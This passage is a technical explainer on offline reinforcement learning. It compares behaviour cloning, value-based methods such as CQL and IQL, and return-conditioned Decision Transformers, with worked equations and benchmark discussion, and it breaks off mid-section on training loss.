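# Decision Transformers and trajectory planners as offline reinforcement-learning policies, compared with value-based methods

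## Learning a policy from recorded data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much numerical reward as possible. In its usual form the program learns by trial and error: it acts, observes the result, adjusts its behaviour and acts again. Offline reinforcement learning drops the trials. The learner receives a fixed set of recorded interactions, collects no more, and has to work out from the record how to act. (Older papers use the name "batch reinforcement learning" for the same problem.)

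There are two broad approaches. The older one estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring and favours actions with high estimates. The newer one, which became popular in 2021, models recorded behaviour as a sequence, much as a language model does with text. It then either generates behaviour associated with a good outcome or searches the model's predictions for a good course of action. The two approaches fail in different ways, which matters most where a failed trial has serious consequences, the situation in which people want offline learning.

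A robot arm has to pick up a cup and put it on a shelf, and its owner has logs of several thousand attempts. A human operator steered the arm remotely in some, and an early control program that often dropped the cup ran it in others. In a few, the cup arrived safely after a long detour. Each log records joint positions, motor commands and whether the attempt succeeded. Can the owner use these logs to get a better controller without first running half-trained ones on the arm?

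### States, actions and returns

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, T, d_0, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states (for the arm, its joint angles and speeds and the position of the cup) and $A$ is the set of actions (motor commands). $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A real camera often misses part of the state, but *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) points out that most offline work treats what the sensors show as the full state.

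A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory $\tau$, one sequence of states, actions and rewards, with probability

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The learner can change only the $\pi$ factors in this product. The environment fixes the $T$ factors, and the learner's only information about them comes from the recorded transitions.

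The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the return-to-go at a given step is the sum from that step to the end. The aim is to find a policy with the highest *expected* return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, which is an average over the trajectories the policy could produce, not the return of one lucky run. If the arm receives a reward of 1 for putting a cup on the shelf and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, its expected return is its probability of success.

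The behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$, is whatever produced the data. For the arm, it is a mixture of a person and a bad program, and there may be no record of which was in control at any given time. This is a problem in practice as well as in theory. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), which describes an engineering platform for robot learning, requires datasets to retain the reward, progress, the acting policy and any human intervention if they are to support more than plain imitation.

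### Why learn offline, and why it is hard

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the offline setting when exploration is "expensive, dangerous, slow, or ethically impossible". The usual example is medicine, where hospitals already hold treatment histories. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) observe that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and would not allow a partly trained one to do so. Robot arms can learn through trials, but a household robot would need a great many of them, in many homes, for each new skill. Old data might replace some of these trials. Levine and colleagues imagine a robot learning to cook a soup with onions and carrots from its records of making one soup with onions and another with carrots.

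The first difficulty is that the learner may have no way to discover a route to high reward if the logs don't contain one. Levine and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the data cover high-reward regions well enough, but they admit that they know of no useful condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

A second difficulty remains even with plenty of data. To outperform the recorded behavior, a policy must act differently from it, so the learner has to estimate the results of actions that nobody took. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model will be used on examples from the same distribution as its training data, but here the goal is to leave that distribution. This problem is called distribution shift, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still lists it as a key challenge.

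The shift has two parts. The new policy may consider actions that the data rarely or never contain in the present state, called out-of-distribution actions, and taking them may lead it to states that no log contains. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes the first part precise by defining the behavioural support of a state $s$ as the set of actions whose frequency in the data at $s$ exceeds a small threshold. The set is empty for a state absent from the data. Taken literally, this means it is empty for nearly every state a robot arm will meet, since joint angles never repeat exactly. In practice, the policy depends on how well a neural network generalises from similar states, and there is little data to check this against. If an offline learner overestimates an unfamiliar grasp, it can't correct the error as an online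 learner would, by trying the grasp and dropping the cup. Value-based methods in particular tend to overestimate such actions.

The field has mainly responded to distribution shift with conservatism, which means staying near the recorded actions or treating everything else pessimistically. Ni and colleagues argue in a position paper that this can go too far when a policy will keep learning after deployment, as robot policies and language models now often do, because an action is hard to recover once training has pushed its probability almost to zero. Their argument is weaker for policies deployed without further training. Distribution shift is most dangerous in that setting because the policy will not learn from further interaction.

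### Behaviour cloning and its errors

The simplest thing to do with the logs is to copy them. Behaviour cloning (BC) trains a policy by supervised learning to give high probability to the recorded action in each recorded state:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\log \pi(a \mid s)],$$

where $D$ is the dataset. Rewards play no part, so a clone of the arm's logs would reproduce the dropped cups along with the successes. Filtered BC removes some of the damage by imitating only the trajectories with the best returns, at the price of discarding data.

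Even with perfect demonstrations, a clone's mistakes can compound. Suppose that it picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. A mistake can carry the arm to a state the expert never visited, where $\epsilon$ no longer describes the clone's error rate, and the clone may then keep making mistakes until the end. This can happen at any of the $H$ steps, with probability about $\epsilon$ at each, and can lead to up to $H$ further mistakes. The expected total can therefore reach the order of $H^2\epsilon$, compared with about $H\epsilon$ if mistakes did not compound. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the quadratic bound is 10 mistakes and the linear figure is 0.1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the quadratic bound is tight,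 since a clone does that badly on some problems. Their method, DAgger, lets the learner act, has the expert label the states it reached with the correct actions, and retrains on all the data collected so far. If the expert can recover quickly from a wrong action, the growth becomes linear in $H$. However, DAgger needs new runs and an expert to label them, which the offline setting rules out.

For years the quadratic bound was the standard objection to cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the quadratic growth came from the analysis. The older argument counts wrong actions one step at a time. The logarithmic loss in the formula above, summed over a trajectory, gives the log-probability of all its actions together, so it controls whole trajectories. For a deterministic expert, $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies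 that includes the expert, the older bound on the shortfall in return is of order $RH\log|\Pi|/n$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and the new bound is of order $R\log|\Pi|/n$. For the arm, which can earn at most 1, the new bound does not depend on the length of the task, provided that the same policy is used at every time step. Where every step can earn a reward, $R$ grows with $H$ and the bound is linear in $H$. If the expert acts randomly, the growth can be quadratic again.

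That guarantee is more useful for text and board games than for robot arms. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that it requires the clone to match the expert in a very strict sense, in which a near miss counts as a complete miss. A clone choosing among ten buttons can press exactly the right one, but a clone setting a motor torque will always be slightly off. The paper constructs control problems in which the ratio of any smooth, deterministic imitator's error in execution to its error on the training data grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system is stable and disturbances die away by themselves. The result depends on the form of the policy, not on how it was trained, so it also applies to offline reinforcement learning on expert data. In a simulation of one such system, sending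 no command at all eventually did better than every learned policy.

The theorem concerns worst cases, which the arm may not face. Foster and colleagues found no loss from longer tasks in an experiment with a simulated walking robot, which, like the arm, has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues found smaller errors with diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, and smaller still when the policy committed to four or eight actions at a time. They also prove that plain cloning works if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough. This suggests that logs in which the operator wobbles and recovers may be more useful than flawless ones.

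### Three families of methods

Cloning ignores the rewards. The methods that use them fall into three families.

Value-based methods learn a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and prefer actions with high estimates. Such a method would use the arm's logs to estimate the chance of success for each way of closing the gripper, then favour the best. It can improve on everything in the logs, but it has to avoid overestimating grips that don't appear in them.

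Return-conditioned policies are much closer to cloning. They are trained by supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the state *and the return that followed*. In use, somebody supplies a target return, here 1 for a cup on the shelf, and the policy produces the kind of action that accompanied such returns in the data. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which takes recent returns-to-go, states and actions as input. A transformer is a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it, learning how much weight to give each one. The items can be fragments of words, as in a language model, or joint angles, motor commands and rewards from a log.

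Trajectory planners model whole trajectories, so they predict what will happen as well as what to do. They use search or sampling to find a trajectory with a high predicted return, then carry out its first actions.

Prudencio and colleagues expect sequence models to stray less into out-of-distribution actions, because the many recorded states and actions along a trajectory keep predictions close to the data. This argument is plausible, but it is based on the models' design, not on measurements. Chen, Ganguly and colleagues (2024) repeat it in *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*, but add that return-conditioned methods can recover near-optimal behaviour only if the environment is almost deterministic and the data cover the possible pairings of returns and trajectories. These assumptions are stronger than those value-based methods need.

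The literature does not divide the field in quite this way, and one term causes real confusion. In control engineering, "trajectory optimisation" means computing the best sequence of actions under a model of the system:

$$a^*_{0:H} = \arg\max_{a_{0:H}} \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{t+1} = T(s_t,a_t),$$

written here for a system without randomness. Something really is optimised. In surveys of offline reinforcement learning the same words name a class of methods that learn the distribution of whole trajectories. Prudencio and colleagues put the Decision Transformer in that class, although it never searches over trajectories at all. They discuss simpler return-conditioned policies under imitation learning, although these work on the same principle.

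### Benchmarks and scores

Most comparisons between these families use a few public datasets. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released the most common one, D4RL, with simulators for testing. They chose simulation reluctantly, because judging a new policy from old logs alone is unreliable. In a 2017 advertising contest that evaluated policies this way, the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline despite an enormous dataset.

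The D4RL tasks that recur most often are three simulated bodies, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which earn reward for running fast without falling, over at most 1,000 steps. Each comes with several datasets:

- **Medium:** one million steps from a policy whose training stopped early. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts its performance at about a third of the expert's.
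- **Medium-replay:** everything that the learner recorded on its way up to the medium level, including its clumsy beginnings. In the original release this came to between 100,000 and 200,000 steps.
- **Medium-expert:** an equal mixture of medium and expert data, about two million steps.

D4RL also includes AntMaze and a simulated kitchen with human demonstrations. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, often by joining pieces of different recorded routes.

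Scores are normalised:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

A score of 0 matches an agent that acts uniformly at random, and 100 matches a reference expert. If random actions earn 20 and the expert earns 3,220, a policy that earns 1,620 scores 50. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that all datasets for one body share the same two reference points, so a 60 from medium data and a 60 from medium-expert data mean equally good running. The 60 from medium data is more impressive, because half of the medium-expert data came from an expert. The meaning of 100 also varies between tasks. For the running tasks, it is the score of a policy trained online by reinforcement learning, while for AntMaze and the kitchen tasks it is an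 estimate of the highest possible score.

The Atari replay data and Robomimic also appear often. The Atari data record what a game-playing agent did throughout its training, so they resemble medium-replay data, but with screen images as observations and joystick movements as actions. A normalized score of 100 usually represents a skilled human player's performance. Robomimic is the closest to the example of the arm and its cup. It contains simulated manipulation tasks with demonstrations by people of varying skill, along with some data from partly trained agents. Researchers normally report the percentage of successful attempts on these tasks.

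D4RL scores can overstate how good a method is in two ways. First, researchers have often tuned their settings by running candidate policies in the simulator, which someone working with a real robot arm cannot do. Fu and colleagues warned that this produces over-optimistic expectations and set some tasks aside for final testing only. Second, they acknowledged that the benchmark does little to test randomness in the environment. This omission bears directly on return-conditioned policies, and recent work has had to add other tests. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) still reports the three running tasks but adds the tile game 2048, in which chance plays a large part.

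## How value-based methods learn from recorded data

The action-value function of a policy $\pi$, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity when all the later actions are optimal. Anyone who knew $Q^*$ for the robot arm could control it as well as possible by choosing the action with the highest value at every step. To estimate it from the logs, most value-based methods rely on the fact that values at neighbouring steps have to agree:

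$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big].$$

The Bellman optimality equation sets the value of the arm closing its gripper now equal to the reward for doing so plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

### One Q-learning update

Q-learning turns the equation into a correction rule. It takes one recorded transition, $(s,a,r,s')$, and adjusts the current estimate:

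$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Suppose the log shows the arm closing its gripper around the cup. The reward is 0, because the cup is not yet on the shelf, and the current estimate for this action is 0.50. In the next state, the best action has an estimate of 0.80. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $0 + 0.99 \times 0.80 = 0.792$ and the error is 0.292. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the error, to 0.529. Repeated updates carry the value of a successful placement back through the trajectory, one step at a time.

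The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values, and training reduces the average squared TD error over the dataset.

The target in this example contains 0.80, which is a learned estimate and may be wrong. Training one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. It lets the learner use single transitions, regardless of who produced them, and combine parts of different trajectories. But it also makes the targets change during training, whereas in behaviour cloning the target is always the recorded action.

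### How bootstrapping becomes unstable

Bootstrapping is fairly safe by itself but becomes risky when combined with function approximation (a network whose parameters serve many states at once) and off-policy data (data from a policy other than the one being evaluated). Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad", and offline value learning with neural networks normally has all three parts.

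A standard example has one parameter, $w$. The estimated value of a first state is $w$ and that of a second state is $2w$. The data contain a single transition, from the first to the second, with reward 0, and both true values are 0. Each update moves $w$ towards the target $\gamma \cdot 2w$, but the target also depends on $w$ and moves further away. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, so a starting value of 1 passes 100 after 50 updates. If the data also included transitions from the second state, updates on them would pull $w$ back down.

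The same thing happens in large networks. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to cross a giant maze, with a reward of −1 at each step until it reached the goal, so no true value can be above 0. In 14 of 15 runs of ordinary Q-learning, the average estimate rose above 0 and kept growing, to more than 900. These runs had an online phase after the offline one, so the result is not purely offline.

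The usual precaution is a target network, a slowly changing copy of the value network that supplies the value estimate used in the training target. This slows the feedback but doesn't remove it, and the runs that diverged used a target network.

### Overestimation

The maximum in the update also biases value estimates upward. Suppose a state offers ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and their estimates carry independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54 because taking the maximum selects the action with the most favourable error.

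The bias accumulates when many such states form a chain in which every action leads to the next state and earns no reward, so that every action's true value is zero. The targets for the second-to-last state are already 1.54 too high, and taking the best of ten noisy estimates there adds another 1.54. Without discounting, the bias reaches 15.4 ten states from the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it levels off near 154 in a long enough chain.

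Offline, the agent cannot run new trials to reveal such errors. The training loss covers only recorded pairs of states and actions, while the maximum ranges over every action available in $s'$. The estimate for an out-of-distribution action can therefore enter the targets repeatedly without ever being compared with an outcome. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named this problem extrapolation error. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes how it can compound until learning collapses. The policy makes the problem worse by selecting the actions with the highest estimates, which often have the largest errors.

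TD3, an online algorithm for continuous actions that predates the offline work, offers a partial remedy. It trains two value networks and uses the smaller of their two estimates in the target (*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2023). If the networks made independent errors, this would cut the bias in the ten-action example from 1.54 to about 0.67. However, two networks trained on the same logs may well make similar mistakes about actions that the logs don't contain. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested standard value-based algorithms on data from a single behaviour policy and found that they performed poorly. The offline algorithms existing at the time also failed to outperform that policy.

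### Staying close to the recorded actions

Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which the 2018 paper introduced, limits the choice of actions. It trains a generative model $G$ to produce actions like those in the data, draws $N$ candidates from it, allows each a small learned adjustment $\xi$ and takes the one with the highest value:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i + \xi(s,a_i)} Q\big(s,\,a_i + \xi(s,a_i)\big), \qquad a_i \sim G(\cdot \mid s),\; i = 1,\dots,N.$$

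The targets use the same restricted choice, so a far too high estimate for a wild swing of the arm does no harm if $G$ never generates that swing. The method requires training a second model and running $N$ evaluations for every decision. Its protection also depends on how accurate $G$ is, since $G$ may generate actions that nobody took or miss a rare good one.

TD3+BC does something simpler. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) added one behaviour-cloning term to TD3's policy update and matched the best offline methods of the time. With $Q$ divided by its average size, so that the two terms stay comparable, the policy maximises

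$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{Q(s,\pi(s))}{\operatorname{mean}|Q|} - \alpha\,\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\right].$$

The second term penalises distance from the recorded action, even if that action was bad. If the operator reached around an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the penalty by itself favours the average of the two, which goes straight into the obstacle. The weight $\alpha$ has to suit the data, because overestimation returns if it is too small and the method becomes cloning if it is too large. Finding the right value normally requires running candidate policies.

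### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2020, leaves the policy free and changes the value estimates. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D(s)}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big],$$

where $y$ is the bootstrapped target and $D(s)$ the distribution of recorded actions in $s$. The first term in the penalty is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down whichever estimates are highest. The second pushes the recorded actions back up. If ten actions have equal estimates and only one appears in the data, the net effect is a push of 0.9 upwards on that one and 0.1 downwards on each of the others. If the estimate for an unseen action then starts to climb, the downward push on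 it grows as well.

Prudencio and colleagues say such methods aim to learn a value function that never exceeds the true one. Underestimating is better for a robot's owner than overestimating, but a heavy penalty lowers the values of good actions that are rare in the data, and the policy drifts back towards the most common ones. These methods also need more computation, because implementations have to sample continuous actions instead of summing over a finite list.

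### Learning without evaluating unseen actions

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) avoids the question of what unseen actions are worth. It trains a second function, $V(s)$, to approximate the value of the best *recorded* action in a state, and uses this in place of the maximum:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\,|\kappa - \mathbb{1}(x<0)|\;x^2\,\big], \quad x = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

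With $\kappa = 0.5$, the first loss is a squared error (up to a constant factor), and $V$ becomes the average value of the recorded actions. A higher $\kappa$ penalises $V$ more for being too low than for being too high, which moves $V$ towards the value of the best recorded action. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 1 and half are worth 0, then $\kappa = 0.9$ gives $V = 0.9$. The second loss averages over the states that followed an action, so one lucky outcome does not by itself make the action look good.

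The approximation is poor when good actions are rare. If one recorded action in a hundred is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, $\kappa = 0.9$ gives a $V$ of about 0.08 instead of 1. Raising $\kappa$ brings $V$ closer to 1 but makes it depend on a few high estimates, some of which may be errors.

IQL also learns values but no policy, so it needs a further step, usually called policy extraction. The original version used weighted cloning, which maximises $\mathbb{E}_D[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)]$. This copies recorded actions and gives far more weight to those whose value $Q(s,a)$ is above $V(s)$.

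### Is the value function the weak point?

Because value estimation can go wrong in many ways, most researchers assumed that poor estimates held these methods back. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They used methods that learn values first and extract a policy afterwards, which let them vary the amount of data for each stage separately. The study covered three ways of learning values, three ways of extracting a policy and eight environments, with 15,488 training runs in total.

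The extraction method often mattered more than the value learning method. Weighted cloning did badly. A method resembling TD3+BC, which follows the slope of $Q$ but stays near the data, did better or about as well in 15 of 16 settings. In a walking task with data from exploratory policies, it scored 191 and weighted cloning scored 99, though both started from IQL's values. One reason is that the exponential weights in cloning let a few transitions dominate. A transition with weight $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^2$, so the policy effectively learns from a small part of the dataset. The main exception was a large AntMaze task with sparse rewards and long trajectories, where value learning mattered more.

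The paper's second experiment compared learned policies with expert ones on six D4RL tasks as training continued online. In many of the tasks, the policy's error on states from the dataset hardly changed, while its error on the states it reached by itself fell. The latter error was also the best predictor of performance. The offline methods had already learned about as much as they could on familiar states and were failing on unfamiliar ones. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, by Park and Levine (2026), reports a similar pattern for imitation on simulated manipulation tasks. Policies with almost identical training errors performed very differently, and error on the states reached at test time predicted performance better. This suggests that the difficulty is not limited to value-based methods.

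Park and colleagues therefore advise collecting data with broad coverage, even if its quality is somewhat lower, and letting the policy make full use of the value function. They also suggest shifting each action slightly in the direction that increases $Q$ during deployment. This improved scores on many of their tasks, but it also makes the policy more dependent on $Q$ being accurate just outside the data, where, for the reasons given earlier, it is likely to be least reliable.

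### Long tasks

The 2024 result does not carry over to much longer tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained offline methods on up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount, for four hard simulated robot tasks. To limit other difficulties, they provided exact state information and broad data coverage, and chose test goals that did not require generalising far from the data. They tested IQL, SAC+BC (a close relative of TD3+BC), behaviour cloning and a contrastive method that estimates values without TD learning. All four performed well when the task involved moving two cubes, but failed completely on the hardest task, which involves moving eight. Using networks with 591 million parameters, about 35 times the original size, did not fix this.

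The explanation they propose is that bootstrapping errors accumulate over the length of a task. To test it they built a "combination lock", a chain of up to 4,096 states in which the right action moves one state forward and the wrong one returns to the start. They compared ordinary one-step Q-learning with a version whose target adds up $n$ recorded rewards before it uses an estimate:

$$y_t = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n \max_{a} Q(s_{t+n},a).$$

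With $n = 64$, the chain of estimates has 1/64 as many links. The one-step and 64-step versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger errors in its values, and these grew with distance from the goal.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show why in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*. Take a deterministic trajectory without discounting, and let $\epsilon_t$ be the error in the value at step $t$ and $e_t = Q_t - r_t - Q_{t+1}$ the mismatch between neighbouring estimates. The true values satisfy $Q^\pi_t = r_t + Q^\pi_{t+1}$, so subtracting gives $e_t = \epsilon_t - \epsilon_{t+1}$. Adding up these differences to the end of the task, where the value is known, leaves

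$$\epsilon_t = \sum_{k=t}^{H-1} e_k.$$

The value error equals the sum of all the later mismatches. If each mismatch is about 0.1 in size and their signs are random, the error at the start of a 4,000-step task is about $0.1 \times \sqrt{4000} \approx 6.3$. If they all have the same sign, as tends to happen with overestimation, the error is about 400. The training loss is equally small in both cases, so a low loss is poor evidence that the values are right.

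Longer targets have a different drawback, which is that they include rewards from whatever the behaviour policy did next. A good grasp gets a low value if the operator then dropped the cup. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) points out that it becomes unclear which policy the values describe. On the giant humanoid maze, Abraham and colleagues measured success rates of 0% with one-step targets, 38.4% with four steps and 6.1% with 64. Their method keeps the one-step target and uses longer sequences only to check the estimates. Since an optimal policy can do at least as well as any recorded sequence of actions, the method penalises estimates that fall below what such a sequence achieved, or that imply a later state is worth more than acting optimally earlier would allow. Its success rate was 75.7%.

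At each step, Xu and colleagues extend the target through the recorded action only if the value network scores that action at least as high as the best of several actions sampled from a cloned policy. 77% of the targets still covered only one step, so the benefit came from choosing which ones to lengthen. This choice has a weakness, because it relies on the same value estimates it is meant to improve. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) also varies the length, and outperforms fixed-length methods across 50 tasks.

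Another response is to divide the task. The 2025 paper by Park and colleagues introduced SHARSA, in which one policy picks intermediate goals and another reaches them. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four of the paper's tasks, and SHARSA did not master them all. Shorter segments can also leave out later consequences of an action. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives a counterexample in which a greedy action earns a reward of 1 at every step but triggers a large penalty after the segment ends. A learner that counts only the rewards inside the segment prefers that action. This is less of a problem for methods that end each segment with a value estimate, because an accurate estimate would include the penalty, provided that the state shows whether the greedy action was taken.

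Most of the striking results from 2026 come from policies that trained further online. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on six groups of long tasks, their method succeeded 40% of the time after offline training alone and 74% after a million online steps. Abraham and colleagues' method rose from 34% to 62%. In a giant AntMaze, Xu and colleagues' method rose from 1% to 87%.

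## How a Decision Transformer is trained and used

A value function takes a state and an action and predicts the return. In 2019 two research groups independently trained networks to predict the action from a state and a desired return instead. The Decision Transformer, published in 2021, does this with a transformer trained on a fixed dataset.

### Returns as commands

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed training a network to follow commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". The training commands are based on the rewards recorded in past trials. If the robot arm earned a reward of 1 between steps 20 and 60 of a log, its action at step 20 is an example of how to earn 1 in 40 steps. Every pair of steps in a log gives such an example, so a single trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million.

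*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) defines a "behaviour function" that can be estimated by counting when there are few states and actions.

$$B(a, s, d, h) = \frac{N_a(s,d,h)}{N(s,d,h)},$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded segments that start in state $s$, last $h$ steps and earn a total of $d$, and $N_a$ is the number of those that begin with action $a$. In their toy example, action $a_1$ in the first state earns 2 and leads to a second state, where the only action costs 1. Action $a_2$ earns 1 and ends the episode. Asked for a return of 1 in one step, the behaviour function gives $a_2$. Asked for a return of 1 in two steps, it gives $a_1$, because 2 − 1 = 1. For a robot arm, a neural network has to replace the counts and generalise between similar commands as well as similar states.

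Hindsight makes supervised learning possible by treating each trajectory as a correct example of how to get the return it achieved. As Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) explain in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, a mediocre trajectory is a poor demonstration of how to get the highest return but an optimal demonstration of how to get a mediocre one. This avoids the standard objection that supervised learning needs the right answer for every example, whereas rewards only indicate how good an answer was. Srivastava and colleagues quote Barto and Dietterich's 2004 verdict on turning a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one, "In general, there is no way to do this."

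Asking for more than a mediocre return is then a separate step, and their derivation shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose that we want the highest expected return from a distribution over trajectories $\tau$ and returns $Z$ that stays close to the data distribution $p_\mu$. The solution is $p^*(\tau,Z) \propto p_\mu(\tau,Z)\,e^{Z/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger departure from the data. This splits into two parts:

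$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) = p_\mu(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_\mu(Z)\,e^{Z/\beta}.$$

The first part says that the trajectories for any given return should look just like the recorded ones, which is a job for supervised learning. All of the improvement is in the second part, which asks for high returns more often. (The derivation treats the whole trajectory as the policy's choice, although the environment's randomness also has a say in it.)

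Srivastava et al. and Kumar et al. both found that a plain network tended to make little or no use of the command, so they used designs in which the command multiplies the network's internal signals. Srivastava et al. got better results this way than by appending the command to the state, which worked very inconsistently.

These were mainly online methods, which repeatedly collected new trajectories and trained on them. Kumar and colleagues also ran a purely offline test, with a million recorded steps per task from a partly trained policy, and the return-conditioned version did about as well as behaviour cloning. A second version, which used the advantage instead of the return, did better than the data. The advantage is how much more an action earned than the state's estimated value, so this version needed a value function. A reader in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that returns alone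 were not a promising label for offline learning.

The policy was also not guaranteed to obtain the best expected return in a random environment. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged this, and suggested that an agent can often recover from mild randomness by reacting to what happened. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later gave this view some support by proving that the learned policies and their values are continuous at deterministic environments, so a sufficiently small amount of randomness changes them only slightly.

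### From a log to a training sequence

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, dropped the time limit from the command and kept the return. Their algorithm first computes the return-to-go at each step of each recorded trajectory:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

Rewards of 1, 0 and 2 give returns-to-go of 3, 2 and 2. These are easiest to compute from the end. The last is 2, the one before it is 0 + 2 = 2, and the first is 1 + 2 = 3.

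Next, the algorithm interleaves the returns-to-go with the states and actions, so the three steps of this example become one sequence:

$$(3, s_1, a_1,\;\; 2, s_2, a_2,\;\; 2, s_3, a_3).$$

Each item is a token, the unit that a transformer processes. Within each time step, the return and the state come before the action, so the model has both when it predicts the action. It reads only the latest $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens. Chen and colleagues used $K = 20$ (60 tokens) for the D4RL running tasks and also tested how much the model depends on this history.

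A return is one number, while a state may be a dozen joint angles and speeds or, in Atari, a stack of images. Each kind of token therefore has its own learned layer, which turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that has the same length for every kind (128 in these experiments). For images, a convolutional network replaces this layer. The model then adds a learned embedding of the time step to each token. All three tokens of a step share the same time embedding, whereas each token in a language model normally has its own position.

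The transformer combines information from different tokens by self-attention. From each token $i$ it computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a content vector $v_i$. Its output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the content of that token and the earlier ones:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}.$$

If the products $q_i \cdot k_j$ for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts how the model computes queries, keys and content, so it can learn, for example, to give a high weight to the moment when the gripper closed. The restriction $j \le i$, called the causal mask, prevents the model from using later tokens. The model predicts action $a_t$ from its output at the token for $s_t$, which comes just before $a_t$ in the sequence, so without the mask it could copy $a_t$ from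 the input. The return-to-go deliberately carries information about the future despite the mask, because it is the label that the action has to match.

For continuous actions, the training loss is the average squared error over the steps in the window:

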